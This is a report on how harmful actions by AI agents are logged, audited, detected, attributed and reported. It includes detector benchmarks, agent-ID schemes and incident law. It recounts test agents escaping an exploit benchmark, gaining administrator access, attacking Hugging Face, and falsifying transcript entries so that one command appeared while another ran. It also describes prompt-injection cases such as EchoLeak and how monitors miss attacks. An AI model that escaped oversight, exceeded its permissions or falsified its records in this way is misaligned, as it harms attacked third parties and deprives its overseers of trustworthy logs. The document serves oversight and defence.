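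A match between the record and the log of model traffic shows that the model wrote a statement, but the statement may still be false. In another experiment, the harness changed a failing test result to a passing one before the model or the record received it, so the record and the traffic log contained the same false result. The log of processes still held the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. The exit code exposed the false result in all 11 altered runs, with no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

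The logging program typically added only about a millisecond to each model call. The outside log took up 2.8 times as much space as the records it checked, although a more compact design would need only slightly more space than the records themselves.

The tests covered programming tasks of at most seven minutes, run by a single operator. None involved a payment or an email, for which a bank or mail gateway would write the second log, in a different format from the harness's.

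### What an auditor can conclude

A firm may want to prove something broader than the accuracy of one record, such as "a person approves every external email". Zhao and colleagues call a claim like this auditable if four things are fixed before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable by this definition. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to some high-risk systems from December 2027, requires those systems to be able to log events automatically, but according to Zhao and colleagues it doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim.

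In the document-agent example by Zhao and colleagues, the firm's statement becomes a claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March complied with version 3 of policy P-7. The policy requires the firm's authorization server to issue a grant naming the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint. A signed-in person must have approved the grant before the agent sent the email. The rewritten claim is narrower than the original because it leaves out emails without attachments and lets one approval cover a batch of documents.

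The auditor can reach one of three verdicts. The claim is *contradicted* if the records establish at least one violation. It is *supported* if there is evidence that the records capture every relevant email, and each email complied. Otherwise it is *undecidable*, and the auditor should name the missing record. Zhao and colleagues work through five states of the evidence.

| State | Evidence | Finding |
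|---|---|---|
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which allows email to any address and includes an approval step | March claim undecidable |
| B | For one email, the logs of the agent, the authorization server and the mail gateway match, and the approval came first | This email complied |
| C | An email to a press address has a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server's complete log holds no grant | This email broke the policy, so the March claim is contradicted |
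| D | An email's entry names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable for this email |
| E | The agent's signed log verifies and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In state A, the auditor learns what the agent could do but not what it did. In state B, the auditor learns what happened with one email but still doesn't know what the agent did during the rest of March.

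The verdict on State C depends on who recorded the approval. The user Alvarez apparently clicked a button to confirm the email, but the only evidence of the click comes from the agent's own interface. The policy requires a grant from the server, and there is none. Alvarez may still have wanted the email sent, and the verdict would not hold if the server's log had gaps.

State D has a gap of that kind. The lost log may have contained the grant, so it would be a mistake to report a violation. The auditor can still report the loss as a failure of record-keeping.

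In state E, the signature is valid but the log is missing one email. If the gateway recorded which program sent each message, it could show whether the agent or a person sent the fourth email.

Zhao and colleagues prove that no signature can fill such a gap. Imagine two versions of March. In one, the agent sends emails *a* and *b*, both with valid grants. In the other, it also sends *c*, which has no grant, and leaves it out of its log. The log is identical in both versions:

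L₁ = L₂ = (*a*, *b*).

The log's signatures, its hash chain and any fingerprint anchored with an outside party are also the same in both versions, so an auditor who has only this log must reach the same verdict in both. That verdict has to be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second version and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. The gateway's log differs between the two versions because it contains *c*.

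More generally, an auditor cannot declare a claim supported if a forbidden action could have happened without changing any independent record. The same reasoning applies to approvals that only the agent records, since the entries would be the same if nobody had approved anything. Contradicting a claim is much easier because one well-documented violation is enough.

The proof assumes that the agent and its operator may omit actions but never invent them. Dai and colleagues showed how easily a harness can invent entries. The result about omissions would hold without this assumption, because the two identical logs would still be possible. State C depends more on the assumption, because the gateway shows only that someone sent the email from a shared account, and the evidence that the agent sent it comes from the agent's own log.

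### What a second writer misses

A second writer can record only what passes through it. If the document agent sent a file through a private webmail account, the log at the firm's mail gateway would have no entry for it and would still match the agent's. To rule this out in the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues confined each harness to a network whose only exit was the logging program. That is practical for a programming task in a sandbox, but harder for an office agent that needs to browse the web.

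*Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes a different checkpoint, a separate component that holds the agent's credentials and has to sign every call to a service. It can therefore record each call as it signs or refuses it. Actions that need no credential, such as editing a local file, never reach the component. The harness can report them, and the log labels those entries as the harness's own account, so an auditor can see which parts of the log have independent support. Figuera's receipts are also incomplete, because they cover only the services that agree to issue them.

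A second writer may record too little even on a path that it observes. The only rewrite that escaped detection in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs changed "failed" to "passed" in a run's final test output. That output never went back to the model, and the process log held only an exit code, which the software did not compare with the record in that test. None of these logs can show whether Alvarez understood the document before approving it. They also cannot show whether a rule such as "disclose no identifying information" was followed, because an auditor would have to interpret the attachment itself.

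The operator may control the second log too. In the study by Dai and colleagues, the operator could have rewritten it, but the model provider kept its own copies of the calls. For the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, all 708 copies matched the second log exactly. For the two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, so the rest could not be checked this way.

Investigators faced several of these problems at once after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and on messages the agents had left for one another on an improvised message board. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, used the board much as Dai and colleagues used their outside log, picking 100 messages at random and looking in the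 transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this sample, it estimated that the transcripts held a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some agents had also communicated through other channels, which the copy of the board didn't cover.

Agents had falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts by making one command appear while a different one ran. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to detect. Agents had also gained administrator access to the system that stored the message board by July 19, before OpenAI copied the board on July 20. METR thought it unlikely that the agents had altered the messages but could not rule it out.

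## How is harmful agent activity noticed?

METR's investigators knew which week to examine because Hugging Face had already noticed an intruder. Even when an agent's actions are recorded, someone has to pick out the harmful ones from many harmless ones, preferably in time to stop the next harmful action.

### What each party can observe

In the glove example, four parties had a sign that something was wrong, but none of the signs was both clear and early.

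| Party | Sign of trouble | Why it is easy to miss or comes late |
|---|---|---|
| Operator (the firm) | The log holds a request for 40 cartons and an order for 400 | Someone has to compare the two |
| Model provider | The text that reached the model includes a hidden instruction | Many harmless web pages contain instructions, and the provider doesn't observe the payment |
| Service (the bank) | A large first payment to an unknown account | The first payment to any new supplier looks similar |
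| Victim (the old supplier) | An email ending the contract | It arrives after the harm |

An operator's ordinary security software may not collect enough to compare an agent's actions with the user's request. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detection system that the ride-hailing company Uber has run on its employees' computers for over ten months. Standard monitoring tools can record that an agent wrote a file, but not what the user had asked for. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a support ticket, and the agent reads the computer's login keys and contacts an outside address. Each step could be routine in another task, so an analyst needs to see the request to recognise the problem.

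Once an hour, ADR collects the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, the tool calls and their results from files that coding agents keep on the computer. Because of this delay, a harmful action has usually taken effect before anyone can react. ADR's records are also only as complete and accurate as those files.

A service that cannot see the prompt can still combine its own logs. Elastic, a security software company, says that logs from a machine can show a program collecting passwords and keys, while a cloud provider's audit log can show someone using them later from an unfamiliar address. Some behaviors also suggest that the intruder is an agent, such as repeating an action that has already succeeded or following an expert command with a malformed one. Elastic recommends using these behaviors as context for an analyst, not as grounds for blocking anyone.

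### Four ways to raise an alarm

A fixed rule looks for a known pattern. Uber added one that scans prompts for passwords and access keys and blocks them before they leave the computer. It flagged 212 different strings, and 206 of them were real credentials. Such rules are fast and need no language model, but they miss harm that depends on meaning. The €18,000 payment in the glove example contains no suspicious string. A spending limit would catch it, but would also catch every legitimate order of that size.

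Software can catch attacks that nobody has written a rule for by learning what an account or machine usually does and flagging departures, such as a login from a new country. However, agents often do new things for good reasons, and some harmful actions look normal.

A language model can compare an action with the user's request, which makes it the most flexible of the automatic methods. It is also slower and more expensive, so operators usually run a cheaper filter first. In Uber's tests, for example, ADR took an average of 18.5 seconds and cost 2.4 cents per task.

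The text that the model reads may also mislead it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a model that allows or blocks the actions of the company's programming agent. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the content of web pages. This keeps the agent's justifications and most injected instructions away from it. But without that text, the classifier sometimes can't tell where the agent got a detail, such as the number of a job it wants to cancel.

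People affected by an agent can complain without having access to it, and their complaints can reveal harms that no designer anticipated. But complaints usually come late, and the person may not know that an agent was involved. OpenAI has used reports from employees to check a model that monitors its internal programming agents. According to IT Brief UK, the model covered tens of millions of runs in five months and flagged every case that employees had reported, and others they had not. It raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest level. These figures don't measure the harm that both the model and the employees missed.

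### How often detectors are right

A detector can miss harmful actions or flag harmless ones, so a test has to measure both errors. Li and colleagues built a benchmark of 302 tasks based on Uber's experience, 42 of them malicious, and compared the detector ADR with three others. They also ran ADR on AgentDojo, a public set of prompt-injection tasks.

Anthropic tested its classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its employees' agents and on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) compares the classifier with people. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured.

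BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a separate test with vaguer instructions. The agent had to do jobs such as deleting old code branches or restarting a service, and the instructions varied in how precisely they named the target.

| Detector and test | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADR, Uber benchmark | 67% of 42 | 0% of 260 | Li and colleagues |
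| Three other detectors, same benchmark | 19% to 40% | 12% to 15% | Li and colleagues |
| ADR, AgentDojo | 100% of 38 | 5% of 55 | Li and colleagues |
| Claude Code classifier, real actions | 83% of 52 | 0.4% of 10,000 | Anthropic |
| Claude Code classifier, clearly dangerous commands | 89% of 1,053 | Not reported | Anthropic |
| People, same dangerous commands | 14% of 1,053 | Not reported | Anthropic |
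| Claude Code's auto mode, vague instructions | 19% of 142 | 20% of 111 | BestHub |

The results for Claude Code range from 89% to 19%, largely because the tests differ in how obvious the harm is. Part of the gap arises because Claude Code saves time by letting some actions through without sending them to the classifier, including edits to files inside the user's project. In the test with vague instructions, 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, and it missed 70% of the harmful actions that did. Another language model did most of the labelling in that test, with some human checks, and whether an action exceeds a vague instruction is partly a matter of opinion.

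Anthropic found that when its classifier missed dangerous real actions, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests whether models can tell permitted from forbidden uses of the same operation. In one part of the test, the small model Qwen3.5-9B classified both uses correctly in 4 of 24 pairs, while the larger Qwen3.5-27B did so in 23.

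The human testers probably did poorly more because their attention slipped than because they lacked skill. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more permission requests. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake could not damage anything of their own. Real users may be more careful, although Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of such requests.

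ADR raised no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%, which would mean about 100 false alarms a day across Uber's 10,000 daily sessions. Uber's analysts found that 49% of the alerts they reviewed were false. Another 17% came from real attack techniques used without malicious intent, mostly by Uber's own security teams testing its defences. The remaining 34% were genuine problems, most often exposed credentials. Nobody knows how many attacks ADR missed in everyday use, because analysts reviewed only the sessions it flagged.

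### Why most alerts can be false

Harmful actions are rare, so even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service handles one million agent actions a day, ten of them harmful, and its detector catches 95% of the harmful actions and flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. No detector in the table did this well on both measures, yet this one would still raise about 1,000 false alarms a day while catching nine or ten harmful actions.

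On an average day, the detector flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 harmful actions. It also flags 999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 harmless ones. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

9.5 / (9.5 + 1,000) ≈ 0.9%.

Fewer than 1% of alerts involve a harmful action. If each alert takes five minutes to review, a day's alerts take about 84 hours, which is a full working day for ten or eleven people. After a few hundred false alarms, those people may become as inattentive as Anthropic's testers.

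Catching more of the harmful actions barely raises the share of alerts that are real. A detector that caught all ten would raise it only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would raise it to almost 9%. This is why Li and colleagues tuned ADR to avoid false alarms, even though this meant missing a third of the attacks in their benchmark.

Benchmark results also look better than everyday performance because harm is rarer in everyday use. In Uber's benchmark, 14% of the tasks were malicious, compared with 0.001% in the invented service.

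### What a second check changes

A second check examines only what the first one flagged, so it can be slower and more thorough. Anthropic's classifier works this way. Its first stage gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reasons about the same information before deciding. With the first stage alone, the classifier flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls and missed 6.6% of the harmful actions. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

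The second stage therefore kept about 5% of the false alarms and 89% of the correct alarms. Applying those proportions to the invented service gives the following results.

| Per day | First check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught | 9.5 | 8.4 |
| Harmful actions missed | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 47 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 0.9% | 15% |
| Time to review at five minutes each | 84 hours | 4.6 hours |

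One person could now review all the alerts, but about three times as many harmful actions would go undetected. The exact numbers are uncertain because Anthropic measured the misses on only 52 harmful actions.

A second check that runs only on tasks flagged by the first cannot catch attacks the first one missed. When Li and colleagues removed ADR's first check and sent every task straight to the slower one, the share of attacks caught rose from 67% to 80%. The change also produced two false alarms and raised the cost per task by 29%.

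The second check works better if it has information that the first one lacked. ADR's second check can look up a tool's source code to see what the tool really does. Without that ability, ADR caught 57% of the attacks instead of 67%.

How many false alarms an operator can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, it tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds another way, so a mistake just means one more attempt. If every alarm woke an engineer or froze a customer's account, the same error rate might be unacceptable.

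### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a run of ExploitGym, a test of how well agents can exploit software flaws, which OpenAI was carrying out with some of its usual safeguards off. METR later found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the improvised message board and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. The two companies' accounts give this sequence:

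| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 July, 02:28 UTC | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction, outside its own systems |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July, 14:14 UTC | Last action, after Hugging Face cuts network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | OpenAI gets an alert about activity on its own systems |
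| 20 July | The companies compare evidence and connect the two incidents |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly identifies its models as the source |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the discovery of an intrusion to a system that uses a language model to sort security telemetry, the data that machines and services send about their own activity. The system flagged the intrusion by connecting several signals.

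Hugging Face noticed the attack late. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, which summarises the company's own timeline, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but nobody gave them high enough priority or combined them in time. The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, and the attack was cut off on the Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

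The invented service helps explain how an attack can set off alarms and still go unnoticed. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the intruders' actions. A detector that couldn't tell intruders from ordinary users, and flagged 0.1% of all actions, would have flagged about 18 of these. Over the same four and a half days, it would also have raised about 4,500 false alarms. The 18 alerts become useful only when someone notices that they belong together. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the blogger skybrian quotes the company making a similar point, that thousands of failed attempts hid the few that succeeded.

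### Why hosted models refused to help

After stopping the attack, Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had done. According to the company's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. They matched these with Hugging Face's logs and sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. The staff used language models for much of this work, and Hugging Face estimates that it took hours instead of days.

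The investigators first tried leading models hosted by other companies. They had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. noze names Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable among the models that refused. A safeguard based only on the text of a request has the same problem as a detector that lacks information about what the user is allowed to do.

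Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own hardware. This also kept the stolen passwords and keys inside the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, though it doesn't object to safeguards on hosted models. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted security teams access to its models for such work.

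### What the operator noticed

OpenAI had far more information than Hugging Face did, including the agents' written reasoning. It also had earlier warnings, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises and OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 details. In late May, an internal team observed agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the team on call advised there was no need to stop it.

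On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal server. Staff investigated and found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The staff took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and fixed the flaw, and testing resumed on 7 July. The managers responsible for handling incidents had not understood why the message board mattered. OpenAI's detectors worked in June and early July, and the failure was in how people interpreted the alerts and passed them on.

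OpenAI (2026) stated on 21 July that its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. However, according to the August report, the alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems, and nothing at first connected it to Hugging Face. On 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials because the intruder had used them, and this connected the agents to the attack. Willison identifies this exchange as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible. The exchange took place a week after Hugging Face stopped the attack.

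OpenAI believes its current monitoring, in which models read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, and OpenAI's earlier monitoring of this kind had focused on programming agents, not research tests. But OpenAI made the estimate after learning what to look for, and METR did not check it. An earlier alert would have helped only if staff had acted on it, and they did not act on an alert in June.

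### What one intrusion can and cannot establish

The case shows that a target can detect and stop agents without help from their operator. Hugging Face could tell from its telemetry that someone was using its systems without permission, even without anything like an agent ID.

Telemetry was less reliable for working out who was acting and why. Hugging Face's timeline describes an agent that wanted to steal the test's solutions, but METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, found hundreds of agents that mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Telemetry was enough to stop the attack, but explaining the attack required the operator's data.

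One intrusion can't provide a detection rate, because that would require knowing how many similar intrusions nobody noticed. Hugging Face was also an unusually capable target, with its own security staff and the hardware to run a large model. The agents were unusually conspicuous too, whereas an agent that sends one fraudulent payment leaves much less evidence. A small firm might have no telemetry and would have to rely on its bank or on complaints to discover the harm.

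Operators have revealed other cases themselves. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's review found that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had also used accounts on four other services, and OpenAI promised to notify their owners. Its statement doesn't mention any owner who had noticed before OpenAI did.

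## How is an incident traced to someone responsible and reported?

Hugging Face cut off its intruders a week before anyone connected them to OpenAI. To find who is responsible for harm caused by an agent, an investigator has to link the action to an agent, then the agent to a person or company. The data that services already collect are often not enough to do this.

Tracing an incident usually starts with an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Chan and colleagues point out that addresses can change and that several users can share one. *Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) adds that one device can run several agents and one agent can use several devices. If the agent runs in the cloud, its address leads only to the company that hosts it. OpenAI's *IP egress ranges* explains that an address on the company's published list identifies OpenAI's network, "not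 a specific user or workspace".

An access token provides more information, because when a user connects an agent to a service through OAuth, a common standard for giving software access to an account, the service can attribute the agent's actions to that account. But the account may be under a pseudonym, and other services can't interpret the token. In the glove example, the bank and the mail gateway would each have a token for the firm's account, but neither token would show that the same agent made the payment and sent the email.

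### What an agent ID contains

Chan and colleagues define an agent ID as, at minimum, a unique identifier for one agent instance. It can also include a description of the system, certificates about matters such as which tools the agent can use, and a link to a legal identity. In identity binding, which creates that link, someone authenticates a person or company and then ties that identity to the agent or its actions. A car's number plate works similarly, since any witness can read it but needs the registry to find the driver.

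*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends giving the agent an identity separate from its user's, in a credential that expires within minutes and renews automatically. A second credential states what the agent may do. It names the person the agent acts for, the task, the permitted tools and destinations, a budget and an expiry time. If the purchasing agent's credential had set a budget of €2,000, a bank that checked it could have refused the €18,000 payment.

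### How a website checks a signature

Other programs must not be able to copy an agent's ID. Most web software identifies itself with a short text called a user-agent string, but any program can send any string. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* notes that requests from that agent can carry a string like an ordinary Chrome browser's.

Web Bot Auth, a draft standard from an IETF working group, uses digital signatures instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the procedure:

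1. The agent's provider creates a private key and publishes the matching public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the web address.
3. The website fetches the public key from that address, or uses a saved copy, and checks the signature.
4. If the signature is valid, the website can log, limit or block requests under that address.

A valid signature shows that someone holding a key published at the address signed the message. It doesn't show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A provider can also abandon one address and set up another, so the standard mainly helps honest agents that want websites to recognise them.

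The signature may also be weak evidence of what the agent did. It must cover the website's name but can leave out the page, the type of request and the content. Anyone who intercepts a request signed this way could attach its signature to a different request to the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend that it expire within 24 hours. Providers can also sign a fingerprint of the content. Without one, a seller could not use the signature to prove that the agent ordered 400 cartons rather than 40.

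### Which schemes are in use

ChatGPT's cloud browser already signs its requests, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*. Akamai, Cloudflare, HUMAN and Vercel, which host or protect websites, check the signatures automatically. Every request carries the address chatgpt.com, whoever the user is, so a website that is harmed still has to ask OpenAI whose agent was responsible. Google signs only some of its agents' requests and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses too, according to its *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)*.

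Payment schemes try to establish what the user agreed to. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, in which the user's authorisation is a signed mandate tied to the contents of the transaction by a digital fingerprint. A mandate for 40 cartons would not match an order for 400. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants authenticate the agent.

China has begun to give AI agents official identity codes. Lin and Zhang (2026) report in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection* that more than 2,000 agents received them at a Beijing conference promoting the new standards. The country's five-year plan calls for further standards on agent identifiers, but Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* finds that the plan does not yet prescribe how to authenticate an agent or establish its authority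 to act for a user.

### Tracing a sub-agent to its origin

An agent can pass parts of its task to other agents, called sub-agents. Chan and colleagues warn that an agent could split a harmful task among sub-agents, and suggest that an ID could link each sub-agent's activities to the agent that created it.

An OAuth extension called token exchange can already record a chain of delegation by listing in the token each party that acts for another, according to *Bounded Agents* (2026). But recording the chain doesn't narrow the permissions at each step, so a sub-agent that only needs to read web pages could end up with permission to make payments.

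*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that whoever delegates a task sign the recipient's identifier, its permissions, the time and an expiry. Suppose the purchasing agent creates a search agent and permits it only to read websites. If the search agent adds payments to its own permissions, the purchasing agent's signature no longer matches. The system also allows only permissions that appear at every step of the delegation, so the purchasing agent can't pass on a permission it lacks.

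Such methods were not yet in everyday use by April 2026, when *AI Identity* (2026) reviewed the field. It found no protocol that could prove which human had authorised a particular action after three or four delegations.

### Who should hold the operator's name?

Attaching the operator's name to every request would make tracing easy, but it would also reveal the operator to every website the agent visited. Chan and colleagues warn that less anonymity could expose people to harassment and discourage whistleblowers. They suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it only when someone needs it, for instance to take legal action. Internet providers already do this when they identify a customer for a criminal investigation.

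An intermediary that knows everyone's identity is itself a danger. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan et al., 2026) describes a Chinese national system that divides this knowledge between two agencies. The Ministry of Public Security checks a person's identity and issues a reference number. The State Information Center links that number to the agent's key without learning the person's name. The agent can then prove to a service that a verified person is responsible for it, without revealing who. To trace the agent to that person, a legal authority has to obtain the number from the State Information Center and then the name from the ministry.

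Neither agency alone can identify the person, but a state that can compel both agencies can. He and colleagues acknowledge this. Some of them work for bodies that run the system, so they are not neutral observers. They wrote before the system's launch, planned for the third quarter of 2026, and report no results from its use.

The system also doesn't always let an investigator trace an incident fully. Registration is voluntary, so a fraudster can skip it where services don't require it, or persuade somebody else to register the agent. If a sub-agent shares its parent's key, an investigator can find the right person but can't tell which of the agents acted.

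A stolen ID points to the wrong person, so an investigator should treat an ID as a lead and check it against the records of the services involved. Chan and colleagues note that even a genuine ID can help an attacker if logs of its activity leak, because the attacker can learn which websites the agent visits and plant prompt injections there. Credentials that expire in minutes limit the use of a stolen ID but don't prevent logs from leaking or being misused.

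### Finding the causes

The name of the operator doesn't explain why the agent did harm. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, developed a framework for finding the causes, borrowing from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to an individual's mistake. They sort causes into three groups:

- **System factors** are part of how developers built the agent. They include its training data, the training method, the developer's standing instructions and the harness.
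- **Contextual factors** belong to the particular occasion: an unclear task, a tool with too much access, or a web page with hidden instructions.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures to observe, understand, decide or act correctly. The term describes the agent's behaviour and doesn't assume a human-like mind.

A programming agent that adds payments to a website could fail at any of the four cognitive steps. It could overlook existing code, fail to understand that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly, choose an insecure form for card details, or leave error handling out of its code.

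Investigators need different evidence for each of the three groups of causes. User prompts, web pages and details of the tools help identify contextual factors, while system documentation and the harness's logs help identify system factors. The model's written reasoning and its actions can help identify causes in all three groups.

Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it.

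| Type of cause | What public information suggests | What an investigator would still need |
|---|---|---|
| System | The harness did not catch the malicious email or the leak of data to an outsider | Documentation of Copilot's defences, and a log of how the fix changed them |
| Contextual | Copilot could read a mailbox that contained the attacker's email | The email, and a log of what reached the model |
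| Cognitive | Copilot mistook the hidden text for a request from the user, or recognised it as malicious and complied anyway | The model's reasoning and its intermediate outputs |

The two possibilities in the last row may need different fixes. Clearer labels on untrusted text could help a model that confuses it with the user's request, but would do little for one that recognises an attack and complies anyway. Even the model's written reasoning may not show which occurred, since it does not always reflect how the model reached its output.

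Much of this evidence is private, so Ezell and colleagues say a report should give the exact version of the model and system, describe the tools and include a redacted log. They say the developer should keep the full log for investigators, along with details such as what was in a shopping cart before and after the agent used it.

Companies may delete evidence of an incident before anyone asks for it. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers opt out of storage. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions. They have not tested whether different investigators using their framework would agree on the causes of the same incident.

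### What a report on a compromised agent should add

*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, September 2026) draws on 23 experts to propose what a report should contain when an attacker has compromised an agent. It adds several items to the earlier framework.

Some agents store notes for later sessions, and an attacker can plant an instruction in them long before it takes effect. An incident report should therefore list what the agent read from its memory and wrote to it. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep certain logs for at least six months, but a log kept only that long may no longer show when the instruction was planted.

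An incident report should distinguish the freedom that designers gave the agent from the freedom it had during the incident. For example, if an agent writes code that exposes private data, the report should state whether a person approved the code or the agent deployed it alone. For each tool call, it should also state whether the agent used a person's permissions or its own. If several agents took part, the report should describe how they were connected and what they sent one another.

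Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company just to make it disclose secrets in a detailed incident report. They recommend replacing free text with fixed categories, each broad enough to cover many incidents. Broad categories protect companies but hide differences that an investigator may need. They do not specify which items should be mandatory, and nobody has yet tried the proposal on a set of real incidents.

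### From a report to a response

In the glove example, the old supplier might want to report the email that ended its contract, but the firm owns the log that shows why the agent sent it.

Chan and colleagues want agents to be able to file reports too. If the supplier used an agent to read its email, the agent could notice that the message contradicted a recent order and submit a copy with the sender's ID. But an attacker could use the same ability to send a regulator thousands of plausible false reports and distract it from a real incident. Tying each report to a verified identity, or requiring proof that a real person is behind it, could reduce the number of false reports, though it could also deter people who need to stay anonymous.

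Someone then has to investigate the incident. Public databases of AI incidents accept reports about any company, but rely on news stories and voluntary submissions and rarely have the agent's logs. Developers have the logs but little reason to publish what they find. Regulators can demand the logs, though Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical staff to analyse them. Article 73 of the AI Act nonetheless requires a national authority to take appropriate measures within seven days of receiving a report of a serious incident.

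Incident reports improve safety only if organisations learn from them and change their practices, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses. The paper also finds that the analysis of AI incidents is still at an early stage.

Aviation offers a way to get more reports. A 2014 EU regulation combines mandatory and voluntary reporting, removes identifying details and gives people who report protection from punishment. Pustozerova and colleagues take this as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with such protection. Confidentiality could also ease companies' fear for their reputations, although Chan and colleagues expect that holding anyone accountable will still take government action. The method may work less well for AI, because so few companies build leading models that a report could reveal its source even without a name.

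### What the law requires

Three laws show how narrow the legal duties to report are.

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | 2 August 2026, but most high-risk rules start later |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | January 2026 |
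| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 in some cases | 1 January 2027 |

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious damage to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73, on reporting such incidents, has applied since August 2026, according to Pustozerova and colleagues. However, an amendment in July postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Because Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, it is unclear how much it requires before those dates.

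Reports usually go to a national authority. If one company makes both the AI system and the general-purpose model inside it, reports go instead to the European Commission's AI Office, which also supervises the system (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

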